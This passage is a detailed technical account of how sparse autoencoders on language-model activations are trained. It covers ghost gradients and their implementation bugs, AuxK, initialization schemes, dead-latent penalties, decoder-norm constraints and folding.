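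| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| All 10,000 (the bug) | 0.00025 | 1 | 0.00025 |

Under the original loss, each dead latent gets a gradient 100 times as large when there are 10 dead latents as when there are 1,000. After rescaling, the gradient is the same in both cases. The bug accidentally had the same effect, because it marked all 10,000 latents as dead and so divided the fixed total among all of them. In a real SAE, the truly dead latents would get even less than the last row shows, because the exponential gives living latents much larger values.

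Google DeepMind tested this explanation by treating all latents as dead for the first part of training. With the original loss, the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered improved steadily as this period grew from zero to 100,000 steps. With the rescaled loss, the length of the period made little difference. This fits the idea that the bug helped by shrinking the gradients of dead latents, although Rajamanoharan presented that explanation only as a conjecture. Google DeepMind also measured the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, whereas Anthropic had used training loss.

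The correction is exact only when the dead latents point the same way. If they are perpendicular, the length of their joint output grows with the square root of their number. Each of 1,000 latents then contributes 0.079 and each of 10 contributes 0.79, a tenfold gap instead of a hundredfold one. Multiplying by the dead fraction gives 0.0079 and 0.00079, so each latent in the larger group now gets ten times as much as each in the smaller group. Dead latents in a real SAE probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Rajamanoharan thought there were likely more principled ways to get the right scaling.

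The rescaled loss still consistently beat the original across the models tested. It performed about as well as resampling, particularly at an L0 between 20 and 100, though the ranking varied somewhat between sites. Removing the factor $c$ made little difference. One effect of $c$ is to give more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, but the ghost error is already larger on those inputs.

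According to a footnote in the post, the method scales the ghost output to half the length of the input activations, whereas Anthropic describes scaling it to half the length of the error. The footnote is probably misworded. In a reasonably good SAE, the error is much shorter than the input, so a ghost output half as long as the input would usually be longer than the error, and the gradient would mostly push dead latents further down. But Google DeepMind found that ghost gradients did keep latents alive.

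The team saw no compelling reason in these results to switch, and it kept resampling as its default, including in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In May 2024, the survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reported that recent results showed ghost gradients to be suboptimal. That description fits Google DeepMind's experiments with the original loss but not those with the rescaled one.

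### Runs that diverged

Google DeepMind also found two ways that training with ghost gradients could fail. One occurred when the sparsity coefficient was very small, although resampled SAEs trained reliably at that setting. Rajamanoharan guessed that the cause was a conflict between two goals. With almost no sparsity penalty, around 1,000 latents that fire on nearly every input can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, but the ghost loss still pushes all the others to stay alive. This failure matters little in practice because SAEs trained with such a small coefficient have an L0 far too high for interpretability work.

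The more serious failure was that training occasionally diverged, with both the original and the rescaled loss, because latents marked as dead sometimes fired strongly. The exponential stays below 1 for negative pre-activations, but exp(20) is about 485 million and exp(89) is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Divergence was more common when the team applied the ghost loss to all latents at the start of training, as Anthropic's bug had done.

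Rajamanoharan replaced the exponential with

$$g_i = \exp(\min(z_i, 0)),$$

which is the same for negative pre-activations and equals 1 for positive ones. A truly dead latent gets the same gradient as before. If a latent marked as dead turns out to fire, the slope at that point is zero, so the ghost loss no longer changes its encoder weights on that input. The team saw no more divergence of this type after the change.

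### Mistakes in other implementations

Jermyn and Templeton called the procedure "a little convoluted" and published it as a list of steps without formulas. *A note on ghost grads* writes out the formulas because its author had seen several implementations that seemed mistaken. At least two added the decoder bias $b_d$ to the output of the dead latents.

The usual reconstruction $\hat{x}$ already includes the decoder bias $b_d$, so the dead latents should match the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ with their decoder directions alone. If the code adds the bias again, they have to match $e - b_d$ instead. In the three-latent example from the introduction, the bias was (1, 1) and the error was (−0.2, −0.1), so the mistaken target would be (−1.2, −1.1). This is mostly the negative of the bias, which is the same for every input. The gradient would then push dead latents toward one shared direction that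 has little to do with what the SAE is missing, and the code would still run without crashing.

The public GPT-2 Small SAEs discussed under resampling had a different bug. Their training code applied the ReLU before the exponential. The ReLU returns 0 for a dead latent, and exp(0) is 1, so every dead latent had a ghost value of 1 no matter how far its pre-activation was below zero. The gradient with respect to the pre-activation was therefore zero. The ghost loss could still turn the decoder directions of dead latents toward the reconstruction error, but it could not raise their pre-activations. A reader of the post pointed out the bug soon after the SAEs were released.

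The name is also used for other methods. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses "Ghost Grad" for a loss in which dead latents predict the remaining error, with a fixed weight that is typically 1/32. This is essentially AuxK, a later auxiliary loss, so the paper's finding that the loss greatly limits the growth in dead latents is evidence for AuxK rather than for the January 2024 algorithm. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) credits ghost gradients to the paper that introduced AuxK. Its own version marks a latent as inactive whenever the latent's value on the current input is at most 0.0001, with no waiting period, and gives the extra loss a weight of one million.

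A reader who finds ghost gradients in a list of training settings therefore has to check the formula or the code. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) varies six design choices when training SAEs on an image model, including ghost gradients, which it describes as an improvement on resampling. SAELens, a library for training SAEs, removed the option in version 6, along with other settings its developers considered rarely used or outdated. The idea of giving silent latents a gradient survived in AuxK and in a penalty Anthropic described on its Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025.

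### The cost of the method and a claimed speedup

Anthropic estimated that ghost gradients roughly double the compute needed to train an SAE. Jermyn and Templeton thought this worthwhile for very large SAEs, because so many latents in those SAEs died even with resampling. If half of the latents in a 100,000-latent SAE are dead, a 50,000-latent SAE in which ghost gradients keep every latent alive has as many working latents for about the same compute. Ghost gradients therefore use less compute per working latent than resampling only when more than half of the latents would die with resampling.

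Google DeepMind measured a smaller overhead. Each SAE update took 50% longer because the decoder has to run twice. Total training time rose by at most about half as much, since the data pipeline takes a comparable amount of time and does not slow down. By the same reasoning, ghost gradients would break even if a third of the latents would otherwise be dead, based on update time alone, or a fifth, based on a 25% rise in total time. Turning them off partway through training did little harm, so the overhead could probably be reduced further. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

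The developer of the GPT-2 SAEs reported that training time had fallen from 20 hours to 3 at similar quality, and attributed this mainly to ghost gradients, learning-rate warmup, and starting the decoder bias at the geometric median.

The 3-hour run was also much smaller, with about 25,000 latents instead of 50,000 and 300 million tokens instead of 1 billion. Anthropic noted in a later study of scaling that the compute for an SAE scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps. At a fixed batch size, half the latents and 30% of the tokens take 15% of the compute, which reduces 20 hours to 3 and accounts for the entire saving. Ghost gradients add work to every step, so they could have saved time only by making a smaller run good enough.

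The GPT-2 results are poor evidence even for that, because the code had the misplaced ReLU. In the published SAEs, 80% to 86% of latents were alive at the first four layers and at least 97% at the other eight, although the ghost loss could not raise any dead latent's pre-activation. The smaller width had kept the number of dead latents low, which hid the error. The developer later found that a correct implementation lowers that number further, but did not repeat the comparison of training times.

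### Withdrawal

In March 2024, Anthropic announced that several of its earlier improvements to SAE training no longer made a meaningful difference, because other changes, including bug fixes, had since lowered the training loss. It added notices to its January and February posts to say that its views on ghost gradients had changed. It held back the details of the newer changes until it had vetted them further, so for a time other researchers did not know what had replaced ghost gradients.

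Anthropic's finding differed from Google DeepMind's. Rajamanoharan had compared ghost gradients with resampling in SAEs that needed one or the other, and found that a corrected version of ghost gradients could compete with resampling. Anthropic had changed the rest of the training method until neither was necessary.

Anthropic's new recipe, published in an April post, left out ghost gradients for the same reasons it left out resampling. Under 1% of latents died without them, and they did not lower the loss. The team had not tested every change separately, so the post does not show which ones kept the latents alive. In the post's small-model runs, which used SAEs with 131,072 latents, 1% is about 1,300 latents, far below the fifth or more that would have to be dead for ghost gradients to be worth using.

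## Initialization and auxiliary losses that keep latents alive

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe initialized each latent's encoder vector to point in the same direction as its decoder vector, a change OpenAI adopted in parallel. OpenAI's June 2024 paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, combined this initialization with AuxK, a loss that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones. Later methods set the encoder biases from data or directly push inactive latents toward activating.

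### Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder

At initialization, $W_e = c\,W_d^{T}$ for some positive number $c$. The two matrices can stop satisfying this relation during training, unlike the tied weights that Cunningham and colleagues kept throughout.

Training raises an active latent's value only if its decoder direction points along the remaining error. If the encoder and decoder start as unrelated random vectors, the decoder direction is equally likely to point toward or away from the inputs on which the latent fires. Suppose a latent has the encoder vector (1, 0) and the decoder direction (0, 1), with no biases and no other active latents. On the input (3, −4) it has the value 3 and adds (0, 3) to the reconstruction, which raises the squared error from 25 to 58, so training lowers the latent's value. If the encoder vector is also (0, 1), the latent does not fire on that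 input. It fires on (3, 4) instead, where it adds (0, 4) and cuts the squared error from 25 to 9. Training would eventually turn a mismatched decoder direction toward the inputs on which the latent fires, but the latent may stop firing first.

The constant $c$ appears to matter less than the direction. OpenAI chose it so that the first reconstructions had the same norm as the inputs, then found that this choice had no effect with transposed initialization and did slight harm without it. OpenMOSS, an open library, recommends searching for the scale with the lowest initial error. But *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind OpenMOSS, found that the scale had little effect within a reasonable range.

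In its January 2025 update, Anthropic drew the decoder entries uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ and set the encoder to $n/m$ times the decoder's transpose, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $m$ the number of latents. Ignoring the activation function, the autoencoder's initial output is then about a third of its input for any number of latents. The post originally gave the range as $\pm 1/n$, and Anthropic later added a correction at the top. Anyone who used the original range with $n = 4{,}096$ would have made the entries of both matrices 64 times too small and the initial output about 4,096 times too small.

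*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested the transposed start and AuxK on GPT-2 Small, in SAEs with 2 million latents and $k = 32$. With neither, up to 90% of latents died. With either one, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell, and the paper attributes most of the reduction to using both together. In a separate test with about 130,000 latents, the transposed start also substantially lowered reconstruction error.

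### AuxK

AuxK adds one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}, \quad \hat{e} = W_d\, z_{\text{aux}} .$$

Here $z_{\text{aux}}$ holds the values of the $k_{\text{aux}}$ largest dead latents and is zero elsewhere. The usual settings are $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$, and a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. As with ghost gradients, $\hat{e}$ leaves out the decoder bias.

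Unlike ghost gradients, AuxK has no exponential and does not rescale the dead latents' output, so the output is trained to match the error at its real size. AuxK uses only the 512 dead latents closest to firing. Because the SAE has already computed their values in the ordinary forward pass, AuxK adds only about 10% more compute.

Two details appear only in the appendix. OpenAI normalizes the main error by one constant from the start of the run, but normalizes the auxiliary error separately for each token because the size of that error changes during training. In large runs, the auxiliary term very occasionally became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). OpenAI sets the term to zero when this happens, because a single NaN can ruin the whole run.

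The formula also doesn't specify whether gradients flow through $e$. If they do, the live latents can lower the auxiliary loss by changing their own error so that the dead latents fit it better. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) prevents this by treating the error as a fixed target.

With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest SAE were dead. The GPT-2 SAEs also lacked the second peak of ultralow-density latents that Bricken and colleagues had seen. AuxK treats a latent as dead and gives it extra gradient if it fires less than about once in 10 million tokens, which roughly limits how rarely a latent can fire.

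The paper does not show that AuxK beats resampling. Its baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, trained with four rounds of resampling, had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer.

Other groups have found large effects. In the medical search SAEs with 9,216 latents, *Explanations that Transfer* cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$ and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$, but left the effect on search quality to later work. *Size Doesn't Matter* compares the usual dot-product encoder with one based on cosine similarity on Qwen3-8B. Without the auxiliary loss, 78% of latents died with the dot-product encoder and 28% with the cosine encoder at one layer. With the loss, almost none died with either encoder, so AuxK can hide a real difference between designs.

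AuxK works less well when very few latents are allowed to fire. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that reviving dead latents took much more data at small $k$. In *SynthSAEBench*, the number of dead latents rose at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss.

### Different settings under one name

Papers that cite AuxK often change it. The setting that varies most is how long a latent must stay inactive before it counts as dead. Simon and colleagues use 256,000 examples, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses 100 training steps on GPT-2 and 1,000 on the larger model Mistral. The threshold is 5 million activation vectors for the weather SAEs and a whole pass over the data in *Explanations that Transfer*.

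*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) tracks how latents fire over 300 batches, which it describes as roughly a million tokens. At its stated batch size of 32,512, 300 batches would contain almost 10 million tokens.

If the window for counting a latent as dead is short, much of AuxK's training signal goes to latents that are only rare. With a window of 256,000 tokens, a latent that fires once per million tokens has a 77% chance of counting as dead. AuxK then trains it toward whatever error is left at the moment.

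The auxiliary loss weight $\alpha$ is 1/32 in most of these papers, 1/30 in the hierarchical one and 0.1 in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The effect of a given weight depends on how the auxiliary error is normalized. Suppose the main reconstruction leaves a normalized error of 0.1 and the dead latents predict nothing. If the auxiliary error is divided by each token's error, the weighted auxiliary term is 1/32, which is 31% of the main loss. Without that division, it is 3%. Still, OpenAI reported that training was not very sensitive to $\alpha$ or $k_{\text{aux}}$, and Wang and colleagues, who tried $k_{\text{aux}}$ from 256 to 2,048, found the same for reasonable values of $\alpha$.

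The treatment of negative values probably matters more. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses only the positive parts of its 256 largest dead latents, so a latent below zero neither contributes nor learns. This was enough for its SAEs, which had at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at the recorded checkpoints, but it isn't enough on other models.

### Latents that AuxK cannot reach

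A large constant offset in the activations can hold a latent below zero on every input, as Simon and colleagues showed for ReLU SAEs. In a TopK SAE the same offset also silences latents with positive values, because the few latents most aligned with the mean activation win on almost every input. Their estimate of the share that starts dead is

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right),$$

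where $\gamma$ again measures the size of the offset relative to the variation between inputs. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is about 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$ the formula gives 94% dead, compared with the 20% that a ReLU alone would silence. Across the 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the measured share was 0.89.

Simon and colleagues then trained SAEs on synthetic data with adjustable $\gamma$. Latents that had only lost the competition returned within about 200,000 steps, as the winners shrank. Latents below zero could return only as the bias $b_d$ learned the mean. After 2 million steps, the bias had moved about 90% of the way to the mean at $\gamma = 20$. At $\gamma = 30$ and above, it had moved 50% to 70% of the way, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. When they froze the bias, the latents below zero never recovered.

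As latents shrink during training, some fall below zero and die. AuxK keeps many latents from falling below zero by supplying a gradient to those that are still positive but outside the top $k$. It did not speed up the bias, and its ReLU gives no gradient to latents already below zero. AuxK made a large difference for $\gamma$ between 10 and 20 but not above 30, where most of the dead latents had been below zero from the beginning.

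The remedy is to start $b_d$ at the center of the data, as Anthropic had done in 2023. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training with no remedy, 25% with AuxK and almost none with centering. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents matched 73. Centering changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, so researchers working only on such models had little reason to notice that it mattered.

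*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) instead replaces the ReLU in AuxK with a leaky rectifier, which scales negative values down rather than setting them to zero. In a synthetic check, this gave a gradient to latents that had previously received none. The check did not measure how many of them became active again.

### Setting the encoder biases from data

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe starts $b_d$ at zero and does not subtract it from the input. It uses the encoder biases to correct for the offset. Before training, the team runs a sample of the data through the encoder and picks a bias for each latent so that it fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs. In an SAE with 100,000 latents, each latent fires on 10% of inputs, and about 10,000 fire on each input. If an offset would have held a latent 10 below zero, its bias cancels that offset.

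The sparsity coefficient then rises from zero over the whole run, so every latent receives gradients on many inputs before the sparsity penalty becomes strong. Anthropic believes this initialization is important for avoiding dead latents but says it did not extensively ablate the recipe.

### The penalty on silent latents

The same recipe adds a small penalty on latents that do not fire. The SAE uses a JumpReLU, which keeps a latent's pre-activation $z_i$ if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and otherwise returns zero. With $f_i$ for the result, the post prints the penalty as

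$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 0.000003 .$$

Taken literally, this formula cannot revive a latent whose pre-activation $z_i$ is below zero on every input. When a latent is silent, $f_i$ is 0 and the penalty is $\lambda_P\,\theta_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, no matter how far $z_i$ is below the threshold. The post gives the slope of $f_i$ with respect to $z_i$ as zero here, so no gradient reaches the encoder weights or bias. Training can reduce the penalty only by shortening the decoder vector, which does not make the latent fire, or by lowering the threshold. The threshold is an exponential and stays positive, so lowering it helps only latents that already have positive pre-activations on some inputs.

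The penalty works if $z_i$ replaces $f_i$ in the formula. A latent with $z_i = -10$ and a threshold of 0.1 then has a penalty of $10.1\,\lambda_P \lVert d_i \rVert$, and the gradient raises $z_i$ at the same rate however negative it is. Anthropic probably used this version. The post calls the term the "pre-act loss", describes it as a gradient signal for inactive latents, and reports that it was "extremely helpful in reducing dead features".

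The signal also pushes up healthy latents on every input where they should be inactive. A latent that fires on one input in 1,000 is pushed up on the other 999, which is why the weight has to be so small.

Implementing Anthropic's recipe in open libraries has required some interpretation. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends switching on the pre-act loss with Anthropic's coefficient but gives no formula for the loss. Its example sets the initial threshold to 0.1. In Anthropic's notation, 0.1 is the initial value of the threshold's logarithm, which would make the threshold itself about 1.1. Either the 0.1 in Anthropic's post is actually the threshold, or the two setups' initial thresholds differ by a factor of about 11.

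A library from the Kempner Institute at Harvard has a similar term that clearly acts on pre-activations. The library averages the pre-activations of only the latents that are silent throughout a batch, then subtracts 0.001 times that average from the loss.

The evidence for Anthropic's penalty is thin. The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* notes that the January update came without code or benchmarks and that other researchers mostly ignored it. Its author found the recipe much easier to train with than Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU method, which had needed about 2 billion tokens, and added it to SAELens. The post reports L0 and how well latents predict known labels, but it does not count dead latents.

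In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted dead latents in cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B. These transcoders are related to SAEs, but each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The JumpReLU version, trained with Anthropic's penalty at the recommended weight, ended with 41.2% of its latents dead, compared with about 3% for three TopK versions trained with AuxK.

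This test does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the transcoders had no biases and so could not use Anthropic's bias initialization. The JumpReLU version also used a different sparsity loss, and Zhuo and colleagues found that many latents die if L0 falls too quickly.

### Activations that fill only part of the space

An offset is only one way for activations to kill latents. Wang and colleagues looked at how evenly activations spread over the available directions, using a measure called effective rank:

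$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the $j$-th singular value in the sum of all singular values, after subtracting the mean. If activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, the effective rank is 4,096, and it falls as a few directions come to dominate. Attention outputs typically reached about 60% of the maximum, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern has exceptions: the paper's own appendix shows a lower effective rank for the residual stream than for attention outputs in Qwen3-4B.

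The team trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the share of dead latents:

| Site | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
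| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs have far more dead latents at every layer. But the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, and at an L0 of 32 the share of dead latents is 46% at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. Something besides effective rank must matter, and Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

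Simon and colleagues propose an explanation for an extreme case of dead latents in the genomic model Evo1. There, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, so only latents that point along those directions can reach the top $k$. Even after centering, 73% of latents started dead. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead latents.

Wang and colleagues leave the activations unchanged and instead start the latents in directions that the data occupies. They draw random decoder directions, project them onto the 768 directions in which the activations vary most, and copy the transpose to the encoder. In *Training SAEs*, Stevens describes a related method for doing this, credited to Anthropic and Pierre Peigné, that builds each starting vector from 80% of a randomly chosen, centered activation and 20% random weights.

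The projection did little for JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's settings. L0 stays high for a long time in those runs, and the latents drift out of the chosen subspace before L0 falls.

With a million latents, the projection alone still left many dead. Wang and colleagues attribute some of these to stale momentum in Adam. At Adam's usual settings, the first gradient after a long inactive period moves a weight by about three times the learning rate. Leftover momentum then keeps moving the weight while the latent is inactive again, for a total of about 30 times the learning rate. SparseAdam, a variant that updates only weights with nonzero gradients, avoids this drift. Together, the projection and SparseAdam cut the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1%.

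Reviving dead latents improved reconstruction only modestly. At layer 15, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, a plain TopK SAE had 16,144 dead latents and a normalized MSE of 0.334. With AuxK, 55 latents were dead and the error was 0.322. With the projection, 4 were dead and the error was 0.317. Reviving almost half of the latents therefore lowered the error by at most about 5%. At layer 7, the projection left 5,308 latents dead and AuxK left only 98, but the projection had the lower error, 0.289 against 0.298.

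## Decoder norms and the sparsity penalty

Both 2023 papers fix the length of the decoder columns at one, because an SAE could otherwise lower its sparsity penalty without becoming sparser. In April 2024, Anthropic removed this constraint and changed the penalty so that an SAE could not lower it by lengthening the columns.

### The rescaling loophole

Suppose a latent has the value 2 and the decoder column (0.6, 0.8), so that it contributes (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction. Dividing its encoder vector and encoder bias by 10 lowers the value to 0.2. Multiplying the column by 10 makes it (6, 8), and the contribution is still (1.2, 1.6). But the latent's share of the penalty has fallen from 2$\lambda$ to 0.2$\lambda$. For any positive number $c$,

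$$f_i\, d_i = \frac{f_i}{c}\,(c\, d_i).$$

The rescaling works on every input because ReLU($z/c$) equals ReLU($z$)$/c$. The same latents fire on the same tokens, so L0 and the reconstruction error do not change. If $c$ can grow without limit, the penalty can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and the SAE becomes an ordinary autoencoder with no pressure toward sparsity.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that rescaling defeats any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero, and argues that decoders with more layers generally have the same problem. It proposes adding the squared norm of the decoder weights to the loss, which penalizes long columns directly. TopK SAEs avoid the problem because they limit the number of active latents rather than their values. Tied weights, which Cunningham and colleagues used, also prevent this particular rescaling, because the same matrix cannot grow as a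 decoder while shrinking as an encoder.

### Unit-length columns and Adam

Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole with a unit-length rule that is older than language-model SAEs. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes the rule in sparse coding for images, where a projection after each update returns every column to length one. According to the paper, a few filters with large weights would otherwise dominate the reconstruction.

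In their first implementation, Bricken and colleagues let Adam take an ordinary step and then reset each column to length one. But the gradient keeps pushing the columns to grow, and each reset undoes that growth. The penalty holds latent values slightly too low (an effect called shrinkage), which leaves some error along each column's own direction that a longer column would remove. Once a latent's encoder weights have settled, the component of the average gradient along its column equals $-\lambda$ times the latent's average value.

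For each weight, Adam divides its running average of past gradients by the square root of its running average of their squares. Both averages include the part of the gradient that lengthens the decoder column, even though resetting the column's length cancels that lengthening. Including it makes the squares larger, which shrinks the part of the step that turns the column. Because Adam rescales each weight separately, a gradient that should only lengthen the column can also turn it.

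If a column is (0.6, 0.8) and a steady gradient lies exactly along it, the column should not turn. But Adam moves both weights by about the learning rate, whatever the size of their gradients. With an exaggerated learning rate of 0.1, the column becomes (0.7, 0.9), and the reset to unit length shortens it to (0.614, 0.789), which is one degree away from its original direction.

The repair is to subtract the part of the gradient $g$ that is parallel to the column before Adam sees it:

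$$g \;\leftarrow\; g - (g \cdot d)\, d .$$

In the example this leaves a gradient of zero, and the column stays where it is.

Most implementations remove the parallel part and also reset the length afterwards. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, explain why both are necessary. A step at right angles to a column still makes it slightly longer: a step of 0.1 stretches a unit column to about 1.005, and over a long run such errors add up. They also prove that for a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the reset alone already does almost the same thing as the subtraction:

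$$\frac{d - \eta g}{\lVert d - \eta g \rVert} = d - \eta\,\big(g - (g \cdot d)\,d\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

The subtraction matters because of how Adam uses the gradient, and would make little difference with a simpler optimizer. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can bring back a small parallel component after the subtraction. The reset then removes it.

Bricken and colleagues call the gain "small but real" but give no figure for it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large public set of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind, both use the subtraction, citing Bricken and colleagues. Costa and Tolooshams describe the improvement as small but consistent, also based on the 2023 paper. The evidence for a step that many SAE trainers now include is therefore one sentence without a figure. The step takes little compute and the argument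 for it is sound, so the thin evidence has probably done little harm.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) resets the decoder columns to unit length just before each optimizer step instead of just after it, so the last step of a run can leave their lengths slightly off. A final normalization after training corrects this.

Stevens gives a few lines of PyTorch code for each operation. The line that resets the lengths is correct only if the code stores one latent per row, but the equations on the same page put one in each column. Anyone who used that line with the equations' layout would normalize the wrong vectors without getting an error message. The subtraction code, as printed, computes a full matrix product instead of one dot product per latent, and fails on any decoder that is not square.

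Unit-length decoder columns also change the effect of other settings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights. If every decoder column has length one, the squared decoder weights always sum to the number of latents, so a squared penalty on them is constant and only the encoder penalty affects training. The same coefficient can therefore have different effects in two SAEs that treat decoder norms differently.

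### A penalty that includes the norm

In its April 2024 update, Anthropic let the columns take any length and multiplied each latent's value by the length of its column in the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 .$$

Rescaling now gains nothing. If the value becomes $f_i/c$ and the column becomes $c\,d_i$, the latent's term in the penalty becomes

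$$\frac{f_i}{c}\,\lVert c\,d_i \rVert_2 = \frac{f_i}{c}\; c\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 = f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 ,$$

which is what it was before. The product is the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, and that vector does not depend on how the SAE divides the work between encoder and decoder. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, or RI-L1. It needs neither resets nor corrected gradients, so training is an ordinary loop.

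Anthropic believed that the free norms and the new penalty were "the most important change" since the 2023 paper. Very wide SAEs had often ended with a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones under the old setup, but with the new one the loss fell consistently as the width grew into the millions. But in the same update, Anthropic also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, stopped subtracting $b_d$ from the input, raised $\lambda$ gradually, lowered the learning rate at the end and clipped large gradients. The team had not ablated every decision, and the post has no comparison in which only the penalty differs. The team also wrote that they aimed to lower the loss and did not address whether a lower loss means better features.

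Any ReLU SAE with free decoder norms has an equivalent SAE with unit-length decoder columns, the same reconstruction and the same penalty. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same under both methods, so any gain must come from the path training takes rather than from the penalty itself.

The starting length may be part of the explanation. Anthropic initialized the columns at a length between 0.05 and 1, and suggests 0.1. Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so a short column can turn further in one step than a long one. In 4,096 dimensions, with Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.00005, a step that moves every weight by the learning rate has a length of 0.0032. It can turn a column of length 1 by about 0.2 degrees and a column of length 0.1 by about 1.8 degrees. Latents would then change direction quickly at first and more slowly as their columns grow,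 which cannot happen when column length is fixed.

The length of decoder columns can also affect how overlapping latents separate. Costa and Tolooshams analyze two latents that fire together in an SAE with tied weights and no biases. With unit-length columns, a small gradient step on the reconstruction error always reduces the overlap between the latents' directions, unless their contributions to the reconstruction are identical. With free norms, the overlap can grow. If both columns are short, the SAE reconstructs too little of the input, and turning both columns toward the input, and so toward each other, can reduce the error. This setting is too simple to predict what happens in Anthropic's recipe, where the encoder can change separately from the decoder. Costa and Tolooshams kept unit-length columns in all their own SAEs.

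### Folding the norms back in

Free norms make a trained SAE awkward to analyze, because a latent's value no longer shows how much it contributes. Anthropic therefore converts the finished SAE into the equivalent one with unit-length columns. For each latent, with encoder vector $w_i$ and encoder bias $b_i$,

$$w_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert\, w_i, \qquad b_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert\, b_i, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert},$$

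while the decoder bias stays the same. Researchers call this folding. The table gives an example with two latents, the input (2, 3) and a decoder bias of zero.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder column | (3, 4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Length of the column | 5 | 0.5 |
| Encoder vector; bias | (0.2, 0.1); −0.1 | (0, 1); −1 |
| **Value before folding** | 0.6 | 2 |
| Folded decoder column | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
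| Folded encoder vector; bias | (1, 0.5); −0.5 | (0, 0.5); −0.5 |
| **Value after folding** | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution, before and after | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 1) |

The reconstruction is (1.8, 3.4) in both versions. The norm-weighted penalty before folding is $\lambda$(0.6 × 5 + 2 × 0.5) = 4$\lambda$, and the plain-sum penalty after folding is also 4$\lambda$.

Folding does change the latent values. B looks more than three times as strong as A before folding, but afterwards A is three times as strong as B, which matches their contributions. Folding multiplies all of a latent's values by one constant, so it does not change which texts activate that latent most. But each latent has its own constant, so comparing values between latents, or between a folded and an unfolded SAE, mixes differences in activity with differences in column length.

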